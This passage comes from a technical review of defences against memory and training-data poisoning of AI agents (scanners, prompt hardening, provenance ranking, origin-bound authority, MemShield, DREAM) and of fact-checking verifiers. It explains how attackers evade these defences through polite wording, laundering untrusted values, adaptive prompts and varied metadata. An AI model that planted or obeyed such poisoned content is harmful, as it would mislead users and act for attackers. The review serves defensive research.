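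Developers filter their training data, but mainly for quality. In tests by Graf and colleagues, such filters removed most of the planted comments, so an attack takes more work but is still possible. A blocklist, such as TildeOpen's for the Pravda network, covers only sites that someone has already identified.

After training, the developer can look for the backdoor itself by trying many possible triggers and watching for sudden changes in the output. This could miss a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, which left the visible replies normal. A monitor that compared the agent's tool calls with the user's request might have caught the hidden call without anyone finding the trigger. False facts have no trigger to find. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal activity to detect them, but the probes missed the most plausible false facts.

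### Scanning what the agent reads

A scanner checks text before the agent uses it, and blocks or removes anything that looks like an attack. Weak-signal attacks have no telltale wording. Dash and colleagues tested four scanners built to detect prompt injection on attacks from MPBench, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning.

| Scanner | All attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught |
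|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

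PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its detector, did best. Retraining greatly reduced CommandSans's false alarms and improved PIGuard on weak-signal attacks, but every version still missed more than half of those attacks. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 documents were poisoned, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless documents.

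Changing the tone of an attack can be enough to evade a scanner. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked office assistants through emails and calendar invitations, wording each attack both as a direct instruction and as a polite description or request. PromptArmor's method, running on a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of the direct instructions but only 6% of the polite versions. DataFilter detected no attacks of either kind.

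In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested false statements that contained no instructions against Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store. Aegis's four-stage scanner blocked none of them, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

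The same scanner caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, with a 3.5% false alarm rate on harmless sentences containing suspicious words. Karunanidhi's abstract gives the false alarm rate as 1.5%, but that figure comes from a version without the final language-model stage, and that version caught only 62% of injections. The full scanner is still capable, so its failure on false statements is informative. Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner would not help, because it would need the user's actual number of playlists to recognise a wrong one. The experiment covers only one system, but the argument applies to any scanner that has access only to the text.

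*Hidden in Memory* reports better results for a different task, finding text written to make an assistant save a false memory. The best scanner, based on Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the planted text. Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes on models' internal activity. With only 125 training documents, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned from clean documents. A probe trained on one model scored close to chance on another (0.48 to 0.54) until the researchers aligned the two models' internal representations, which raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.85. Neither method tests whether the memory is false, and the main injection tests used a single attack template, so high scores may partly reflect how recognisable that template is.

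### Restricting what gets written

The simplest restriction is to tell the model not to save memories on the instructions of outside documents. *Hidden in Memory* calls this prompt hardening and tests a plain version, one refined automatically against attacks, and the plain version combined with spotlighting. Spotlighting puts markers around outside content and reminds the model not to form memories from it. The researchers then let the attacker adapt to the defended prompt. The table gives the share of false behaviour memories that each model saved when it managed its own memory.

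| Model | No defence | Refined hardening | Refined hardening, adaptive attack | Hardening and spotlighting | Hardening and spotlighting, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
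| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek.)

Plain hardening alone stopped every attack on Gemini but left GPT-5.5 saving 94.6% of the false memories. The refined version worked well on every model until the attacker adapted, and then Kimi's rate rose tenfold. Developers therefore need to test a prompt on the model they intend to use, against attackers who know about the prompt. Without spotlighting, both forms of hardening still let the models save memories when users asked directly.

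Torres and colleagues moved part of the decision out of the model. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each proposed entry, then applies fixed rules to the scores. Its middle policy calculates a vulnerability score

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

where *t* is the type of content (1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact) and *o* is the origin (1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender). The policy saves the entry if *V* is below 0.6 and a separate usefulness score is above 0.4.

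An instruction from an untrusted sender scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. If the same sender claims that a colleague's email address has changed, the score is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, although saving the wrong address could send confidential messages to the attacker. A plain fact scores 0 whoever sent it. The usefulness score includes a judgement of the information's reliability, but an entry rated essential passes even with the lowest reliability. These rules may partly explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of the politely worded attacks when the agents ran on ChatGPT or Gemini models.

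The strictest policy adds checks for sensitive content, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. It rejects any entry that looks likely to change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks whether an attack has manipulated the first model's scores. This policy admitted 15% of the attacks on average with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that reviews entries as the agent retrieves them. With this addition, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour with the three larger models and 20% did with Llama, compared with about 60% across all agents and models without a defence.

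In tests by Torres and colleagues, the defence made the agents only slightly less useful. They gave the agents a simulated working week of emails and meetings, then asked questions and set tasks based on it. For A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the stricter configurations. The simplest policy sometimes reduced usefulness more, because Llama rejected honest entries as well as malicious ones when applying it. Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. The protection could be weaker in practice, since adapting their attacks helped attackers considerably against some hardened prompts.

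### Ranking entries by provenance

A system can also save everything but favour entries from trusted sources when it retrieves them. Provenance is the record of where an entry came from and who handled it. In Aegis, Karunanidhi assigns each entry a trust value *τ* based on the channel it arrived through, such as 0.7 for the user's own conversation and 0 for web pages and other untrusted sources. The two most relevant terms of the retrieval score are

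*w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × *τ*

where *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are weights. A trusted conversation therefore gets a bonus of 0.7*w*ₜ, and an untrusted entry outranks it only if its similarity to the question is higher by more than 0.7*w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

With Aegis's original weights (*w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15), this margin is 0.175. The false memories repeated wording from the questions, and their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. This exceeded the margin, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which widened the margin to 0.544.

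| Contents of the store | Correct answers, no provenance ranking | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories and about a fifth of the honest text untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the genuine answers untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% makes the method look better than it is, because the honest untrusted text contained no answers and only distracted the model. In the last row, the changed weights excluded all the genuine evidence. An untrusted entry would need a similarity above 1.04 to outrank a trusted entry with a similarity of 0.5, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. In a store of about 250 exchanges on related subjects, trusted entries filled all 15 places in the model's context. The model usually said it did not know, which is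 less dangerous than a false answer, but the memory had become almost useless.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight is usable in such a system, but the experiments tested only two settings. Weights of 0.50 and 0.25 would give a margin of 0.35, just enough to stop these false memories while giving honest untrusted entries a better chance. Karunanidhi would reply that the similarities of honest entries vary by about as much as an attacker can gain, so any margin that stops the attack also excludes honest text. That is plausible, especially since a more skilful attacker could gain more than 0.32, but nobody has tested it.

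Instead, Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context untrusted entries can fill, though Aegis does not yet do this. The limit would have to be very low. In the undefended test, the three false memories for each question filled a fifth of the context, so a limit of one-fifth would have admitted all of them.

### Origin-bound authority

Provenance can also determine which actions a retrieved memory entry may authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that an entry may not authorise an action that its source could not, however often the entry has been summarised or repeated.

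Suppose an email from a stranger gives a new bank account number for a supplier. The agent may summarise the email, or a trusted tool may repeat the number after receiving it as input. The attacker may also plant the number in several places to make it look confirmed. Louck calls these tricks laundering, because each can hide that the number came from a stranger.

Under origin-bound authority, the system labels the email as untrusted when it arrives, based on its channel and not its wording. Summaries and tool outputs that draw on the email inherit the label. The agent may still mention the account number in an answer, but it can pay into the account only if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the number, or if the user approves that exact payment. The user's approval works only once. The confirmation step resembles a grounding check,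 but it covers only the value that an action depends on.

Louck compared this rule with other defences on eight models. Content scoring checks whether an entry looks harmful and accepts a claim that several entries repeat. Lineage tracking records which earlier entries a new one was derived from. Capability control restricts what untrusted data can do within a session but assumes stored memory is clean. The attack rates measure how often the agent took the attacker's action.

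| Defence | Direct attack | Attack after laundering | Acts on a genuine but unconfirmed untrusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Capability control | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When a genuine value came from an untrusted source without confirmation, origin-bound authority required the user to approve the action. In a separate test, removing the trusted-confirmation route kept attacks at zero but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

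The other approaches remained inadequate under stricter settings. Louck had a language model rate how malicious each entry looked, then varied the score at which the system blocked it. A threshold that cut the success rate of laundering attacks to 3.7% also blocked two-thirds of legitimate actions, while one that allowed all legitimate actions let 25.9% of the attacks succeed. A stricter form of lineage tracking, which refuses any entry with an unclear history, stopped laundering through summaries, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded because the tool's output had a clear and apparently trustworthy history. It also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

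Louck wrote the test versions of the competing defences, so the table does not measure particular products. The zeros also follow largely from the rule itself, because no untrusted value can cause an action if the system labels every source correctly. Louck checked this by computer for a small model of the system with three memory entries and up to two sessions, and gave a partly manual argument for larger ones. It is harder to know whether a real system can label sources correctly and trace which retrieved value the agent used. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded despite the two-source threshold, and requiring a third source brought this back to zero.

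Origin-bound authority avoids the worst result in Karunanidhi's experiments, since untrusted evidence remains available for answering questions. But it does not prevent false answers, such as a wrong number of playlists or a recommendation shaped by an invented brand preference, because these affect only what the agent tells the user. Louck's system can show where such a claim came from but leaves the user to judge it.

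### Comparing entries with one another

A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, looks for memory entries that lead the model to unusual conclusions. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the system has the model reason from each retrieved entry separately and removes entries that lead to reasoning different from the consensus. It saves the mistakes it finds as lessons in a second memory, which the agent consults later.

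This works only if most of the retrieved entries are unpoisoned. In the original AgentPoison experiments, a triggered request usually retrieved only poisoned entries, so the consensus would have been the attacker's. That may be why, in tests by Liu and colleagues on one set of health records, A-MemGuard cut AgentPoison's success rate only from 100% to 65%, but cut MINJA's from 91% to 14%. Torres and colleagues add that the method does not suit memories that store facts instead of worked examples, because a phone number or a meeting time has no reasoning to compare.

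Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026) assume that an attacker plants several entries at about the same time, from the same account and in the same session, so their system, *MemShield*, compares the entries' metadata instead of their content. For each group of retrieved entries, it calculates the share of pairs written close together in time, how much the entries' authors overlap, and the largest share of entries with the same context tag.

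In one example, the agent retrieves three planted entries, written two seconds apart by one author in one session, and an older encyclopedia entry. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, which gives 0.50. The four entries have two authors, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, and three of them share a session, which gives 0.75. *MemShield* combines the three numbers into a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the group. When a group scores below the threshold, a language model judges each entry.

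Across 48 combinations of model, retriever, dataset and attack, *MemShield* flagged 99% of poisoned groups, compared with 38% for the language model alone. Comparing authors, times and sessions reached 99% by itself. The system also flagged 9.6% of clean groups on average, and this rate exceeded the 10% target in 23 combinations. Honest entries could have the same pattern as poisoned ones, for instance if a user gives an assistant several related facts in one conversation.

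An attacker can avoid the pattern with some effort. When Deshmukh and colleagues varied the authors, detection fell to 73%, and when they varied authors, times and sessions together, it fell to 47%. The defence also does not cover single poisoned entries, because it has nothing to compare them with. One false memory was enough in the attacks Pulipaka and colleagues studied.

### Repairing a poisoned store

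If poison has already reached the memory, the operator can try to weaken it without knowing which entries are false. DREAM, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its retrieval score by that weight. Between tasks, it adds a little random noise to every entry's embedding and calculates

*R* = *s* + *p* + e^(2(*s* − 1))

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the embedding before and after the noise. The middle term, *p*, is higher when the disturbed embedding is much closer to its original position than to the average of the whole store. DREAM treats an entry as suspicious if its *R* is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Over repeated rounds, it reduces the weights of suspicious entries until the agent hardly ever retrieves them, and restores the weights of entries that look normal and have helped with past tasks.

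The table shows attack success rates with GPT-5.4-mini. The AgentPoison rates count completed attacks, while the MINJA rates count successes over the whole interaction. The first two datasets contain health records, and StrategyQA contains general questions.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% | 12.1% | 0% |
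| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% | 68.6% | 12.0% |

DREAM also improved accuracy on ordinary requests, from 70.8% to 85.0% in the AgentPoison test on eICU, and used 37.7% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard to answer ten queries. Other defences did better in some tests. A language model that reviewed the retrieved entries reduced MINJA's success rate on StrategyQA to zero, compared with 12.0% under DREAM. With a different retriever, DREAM's accuracy on StrategyQA was 36.5%, against 50.5% for a simple text classifier.

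The results are strong, but the explanation for them is less convincing. Liu and colleagues describe the three terms of *R* as measuring different properties, yet the third is calculated entirely from *s*, so it adds no new information about the entry. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, *s* depends only on chance and the embedding's length, not on its direction, which represents the entry's meaning. The score can therefore distinguish entries only by their embeddings' lengths and their positions relative to the average. The poisoned entries in the experiments evidently differed from the clean ones in these respects, but a false entry could resemble clean entries in both.

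DREAM could also weaken legitimate memories. Under its published rules, an entry regains weight only if it has a record of being useful, so a fact the agent rarely needs, such as an allergy the user mentioned once, might fade. The settings also need tuning, because the question-answering agent required six times as much noise as the health-records agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method might design entries to pass it. They tested neither this nor isolated, plainly worded false facts like those in Karunanidhi's experiment.

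## How a grounding check works

A grounding check can catch a plainly worded falsehood from an accepted source, which screening and provenance rules tend to miss. It works only if the evidence covers the subject and the checker bases its verdict on that evidence.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most checkers of long answers follow a procedure that the FActScore method introduced in 2023. The checker splits the answer into short claims, finds evidence for each one, and compares the claim with the evidence. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used this procedure to audit encyclopedia articles that language models had written from parametric knowledge alone. A model extracted up to ten claims from each article. Each claim had to contain no opinion, state one thing about its subject, and name that subject so that the claim made sense outside the article.

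Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that they can return a laptop within 60 days if they have the receipt, and that the shop will pay the postage. The shop's returns policy allows 30 days, requires a receipt and does not mention postage. The policy supports the claim about the receipt, refutes the claim about 60 days, and provides insufficient evidence for the claim about postage. A checker that gave the whole sentence one verdict could not show which part was wrong, and might pass it because some of it was right.

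In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) measured how much splitting claims helps. Their system, which their company sells, breaks each claim into parts and accepts it only if the parts hold. One of their datasets pairs full-length news articles with multi-sentence summaries, 57 of which are unsupported. The system caught 33 of the 57, while a model that read each summary as a whole caught 21. Most of the extra errors it caught were single wrong details, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. However, splitting also made the system stricter. On a set of Wikipedia claims, it accepted 71% of the supported ones, while the other model accepted 88%. It often rejected supported claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

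The search for evidence should be partly independent of the answer being checked. Saeed and Razniewski search only for the article's subject, so the article's wording cannot bias the search towards pages that agree with it. This helps guard against poisoning, because an attacker who invents a specific story can also publish the pages that best match it. But a general page about the subject may not cover the claim.

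A model's judgement of a claim can also influence the search for evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system whose search depends on documents that Llama 3.1 writes about the claim. When they asked the model for supporting, refuting or neutral documents, about half of the evidence retrieved with each version was unique to it. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it judged false, which tilted the search against that claim. If poisoning made the model judge a true claim false, the same refusal would tilt the search against it.

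### Why silence is not refutation

Evidence refutes a claim only if the two contradict each other. The claim that the shop has a 30-day limit is false if customers have 60 days, but a policy that doesn't mention postage is compatible with either answer about postage. An omission is evidence against a claim only when the source should be complete on that point, and even an official register may lack a recent entry.

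Separating refuted claims from those the source can't settle can greatly change the result of an audit. Saeed and Razniewski checked articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, and found that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had too little information to settle 30.5%. With only two verdicts, nearly 32% of the claims would have failed, although Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of those.

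"Refuted" was also the least reliable verdict. A human reviewer checked 99 verdicts from the Wikipedia audit, 33 of each kind, and classed 37 of the claims as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as insufficient. The reviewer therefore agreed with at most 24 of the 33 refutations, or 73%, but with about 88% or more of each of the other two verdicts. The checker was a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, so a stronger one might do better.

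Stronger models can still treat a failure to find support for a claim as evidence against it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used claims that expert curators of scientific databases had accepted or rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the curators on 60.3% of 406 molecular biology claims when it had one reference abstract for each claim, but on only 52.2% when it had five abstracts from a search instead. In both cases, this error led it to return too many refutations.

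The results for nuclear physics are more extreme. The test had 85 claims that a particular nucleus has a long-lived excited state, and only 8 of them were false. FIRE, a checker that keeps searching until its model is confident, agreed with the curators on 8% of the claims and abstained on 12%, so it was wrong on about 80%. Most of those errors must have been true claims that it rejected.

A system that abstains would withhold a claim whether the verdict is "refuted" or "insufficient", but the operator should respond differently to each. A refuted claim conflicts with the evidence, so someone should find out which is wrong. An insufficient verdict is a reason to search further. Ai and colleagues built a system that records the relevant facts from each paper and searches again until a separate judge finds the record sufficient. The system's verdicts matched the curators' on 78% of 305 claims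 about which molecules bind to which cell receptors, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after a single search.

### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model takes the evidence and the claim as a pair and estimates whether the evidence implies the claim (supported), contradicts it (refuted) or does neither (insufficient). A language-model judge is a general model that receives the same two texts in a prompt and gives a verdict. Judges need no special training, but running a large model on every claim can take more computation than writing the answer did.

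LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers of both kinds on eleven datasets labelled by people. The task is to decide whether the supplied documents support a statement, so a checker that accepts a true but undocumented statement has made an error. The benchmark has only two labels and counts refuted and insufficient claims together as unsupported. It scores each dataset by balanced accuracy,

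½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

which is 50% for a checker that guesses at random or accepts everything.

In November 2026, decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text, held the top five places. Hobbs and Hinson report that these five averaged 78.5% to 79.5%, and that their own system, which combines two decision models with a general language model, scored 79.5%. The gaps between these scores are too small to mean much. Scores differ far more between datasets. The combined system scored 91% on one dataset of reasoning steps but 60% on answers to experts' questions, where the leading decision models did no better. Larger models do not always score higher. On the long news summaries, FactCG, a small specialised checker, scored 70.1%, more than any of the six published systems with the highest averages.

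Checkers with similar scores can make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with its three components on the same 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
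| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The general language model scored only about one point higher than the first decision model, but it let through 20.5% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32.2% for the decision model. The first column of figures shows how many good claims the system would lose, and the second matters most for stopping poison.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, and Jev, a decision model. On 495 claims, Astra and Jev had nearly equal balanced accuracy (73.8% and 73.3%), but Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23%. Astra made these errors even though it had the right document, and more reasoning effort only lowered the share it accepted to 13%. It also cost 187 times as much to run as Jev. None of these tests used claims that an attacker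 had written to get past the checker.

### Graph lookup and formal proof

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". To check a claim, the system turns it into a triplet and looks for a match in the graph. This comparison is easy to inspect, but it works only for relations that the graph contains. The medical check described below had a plain accuracy of 78.1%. That looks similar to the leaderboard results, but plain accuracy depends heavily on the mix of passages in the test.

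*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that requires a formal proof of each answer from attested data, which are values that a trusted tool has fetched and recorded with their query and source. For example, a user might ask which US state in a table has the highest rate of HIV. A language model writes the question as a formal statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The model then uses the tools to fetch the figures, chooses an answer, and proposes a proof that the answer follows from them. The system publishes the answer if Lean's proof checker accepts the proof, and abstains if the model cannot find a valid one.

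The model cannot create attested values itself, so an answer that comes only from its memory cannot be verified. The proof also needs rules that connect the table's cells to facts about the world, for instance that a number in a certain column is the HIV rate of the state in that row. Someone has to audit these rules for each source beforehand.

In one test, Ren's system answered all 120 numerical questions correctly. The same model answered 114 correctly with the same tools but no proof check, and 107 with only the table. The formal statements for this test had been prepared in advance. When the model wrote them itself, 3.3% of Claude Sonnet's statements and 1.7% of Claude Opus's misrepresented the question. Lean cannot detect this kind of error, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. The method suits tables much better than prose, since a claim such as "this drug is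 usually well tolerated" has no obvious formal equivalent.

### Verdicts that outlast the evidence

A language model may reach the right verdict on a claim because it read the evidence or because it already knew the answer. Ordinary accuracy tests do not separate the two. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test that does. The researchers gave a model a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. Once the supporting sentences are gone, the model should change its verdict to "insufficient".

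The table shows results on FEVER, a set of claims written from Wikipedia. The last two columns give the share of the original accuracy that remained, which should be close to zero.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
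| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the verifier in the table that was most accurate but depended least on its evidence, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. Its training examples always included the evidence, and Deng and colleagues had left out claims for which the right verdict was "not enough information", so the model had no examples of when to give that verdict. When they added a second copy of each example, with the evidence deleted and "not enough information" as the right answer, the problem nearly disappeared and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The improvement carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19 that were not in the training data.

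Some of the persistence may be legitimate, because documents often repeat themselves and a sentence that nobody deleted may still support the claim. But repetition can hardly explain the 89%, because the fine-tuned model's first citations already included 85% of the sentences annotators had marked as evidence, and the researchers then deleted whatever it cited next.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct conflict by asking models to mark answers as correct or incorrect according to a reference answer, then replacing the reference with a false one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Its most common error was to reject an answer that matched the reference it had been given. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not solve the problem. The drop almost vanished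 when the new reference agreed with what the model already believed, so the models could follow the procedure, but their own knowledge overrode the reference when the two conflicted.

GPT-5 did much better in the same test, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell to 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the version without reasoning. More capable models may therefore follow the evidence more faithfully, and the worst figures probably do not apply to the best current models. Deng and colleagues also tested only small or older models.

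### If the verifier is poisoned

Using parametric knowledge often makes a verifier look better, because most of what it learned in training is true. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o rejected answers that were in fact false. But if the verifier has learned an attacker's falsehood, such as that a safe drug is dangerous, relying on parametric knowledge could lead it to reject a correct reference and approve the false claim. It might also approve the claim when the evidence contains nothing about it. The check would then appear to confirm the falsehood independently, although the answer and the verdict both came from the same poisoned data.

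A verifier could learn the same planted falsehood as the model it checks without anyone targeting the verifier. Operators often use the same model to write and to check, and models from different companies train on much of the same web text. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document stating that it was synthetic and false, and the model still absorbed all but the most absurd claims. A developer who knows about a planted falsehood therefore has to remove it from a verifier's training data rather than just label it.

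None of these experiments tested a poisoned verifier, so the size of the risk is unknown. Bakke and Heggelund's results could be a warning sign. The final verdicts of the system they studied stayed stable even though much of the evidence differed between versions. This could be because all the evidence pointed the same way, or because the model largely ignored it.

Before relying on a verifier, an operator can test whether it follows the evidence by deleting the evidence for some claims, reversing it for others, and counting how often the verdict changes as it should. The test is most informative on invented facts, which the verifier cannot know from training. The test may still miss a single poisoned belief, because a verifier can follow the evidence on most subjects and ignore it on one.

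### A medical check against a knowledge graph

To check the output of the medical models they had poisoned, Alber and colleagues compared it with a graph of medical relationships instead of asking another model whether it was true. They built the graph from BIOS, a collection of relationships that a program had extracted from PubMed papers and abstracts. After they removed synonyms, the graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

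GPT-4 first extracts the medical claims from a passage as triplets. A small language model trained on PubMed searches then turns each part of a triplet into an embedding, which the check uses to find the closest concepts and relations in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma", even if the graph contains only the second term. If an exact match exists, the check ignores the approximate ones, because two similar medical terms can mean different things. The check flags a passage if it contains claims with no match in the graph.

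The check must handle negated claims separately because almost all relations in the graph are positive. For example, the claim that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke (a stroke caused by bleeding) has an embedding close to that of the positive triplet "aspirin, may treat, haemorrhagic stroke". The check detects the negation, looks for the positive triplet in the graph, and reverses the result. Here the triplet is not in the graph, so the check correctly accepts the negated claim.

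This rule treats a missing triplet as false, even though the graph may be incomplete. It therefore rejects true claims that the graph lacks and accepts false denials of them. For example, if an attacker's article denied that a useful drug treats a disease, and BIOS lacked that relation, the check would accept the denial. It cannot return a verdict of insufficient evidence in such cases.

A test with another graph, the US National Institutes of Health's UMLS, shows the effect of missing facts. UMLS is mainly a dictionary of synonyms and has few other relations. It has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, for example, and contained only about 11% of the true relations in the test. With UMLS, the check caught 94.5% of harmful passages, slightly more than with BIOS, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 92% of harmless ones.

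### What the reported accuracy implies

With BIOS, the check had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its precision was 80.3%, so about four in five flagged passages were harmful, and its accuracy was 78.1%. These three figures are enough to work out the mix of passages in the test. Let *h* be the share that were harmful. The check correctly flagged 0.919*h* of all passages and missed 0.081*h*. Since correct flags were 80.3% of all flags, the false ones came to

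0.919*h* / 0.803 − 0.919*h* = 0.225*h*

The missed passages and the false flags together make up the 21.9% of verdicts that were wrong:

0.081*h* + 0.225*h* = 0.219, so *h* ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful. The results for UMLS and for the other two embedding models that Alber and colleagues tried imply the same share. The check wrongly flagged 0.225 × 0.71, or about 16%, of all passages. About 29% of all passages were harmless, so the check flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

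A model in use would probably produce a far smaller share of harmful passages than the test contains. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 passages from the test and to 1,000 passages of which 5% are harmful.

| Passages | Test mix, 71% harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 657 | 46 |
| Harmful and missed | 58 | 4 |
| Harmless but flagged | 161 | 536 |
| Harmless and passed | 124 | 414 |
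| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 8% |

If 5% of 1,000 passages are harmful, the check flags 582 passages, 46 of which are harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 13 flagged passages to find one harmful one. Only 4 of the 418 passages the check lets through are harmful, which lowers the rate from 5% to about 1%, but the check also blocks more than half of what the model writes.

The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.7%, but a program that flagged every passage would score about 83% on this test because 71% of the passages are harmful. Balanced accuracy is a better measure, and it works out to about 68%. That is well below the leading checkers on LLM-AggreFact, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. Alber and colleagues showed that a check with no access to the poisoned model can catch most of its harmful output. This version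 raises too many false alarms to be practical in a hospital, but a more complete graph and an "insufficient" verdict should both reduce them.

### Supplying evidence and checking against it

Alber and colleagues tried three remedies on the poisoned model itself, none with significant success. One put an instruction to follow the best medical evidence before each prompt. Another searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each prompt and added it as context. The third fine-tuned the model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

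The same measures might work better in a modern assistant. The models that received the cautionary prompt and the abstracts had not been trained to follow instructions, so they could only continue a request to be careful as they would any other text. The retrieval test was also narrow, because the search returned only nine different abstracts for the whole set of prompts. An abstract that mentioned the right drug may not have addressed the false claim.

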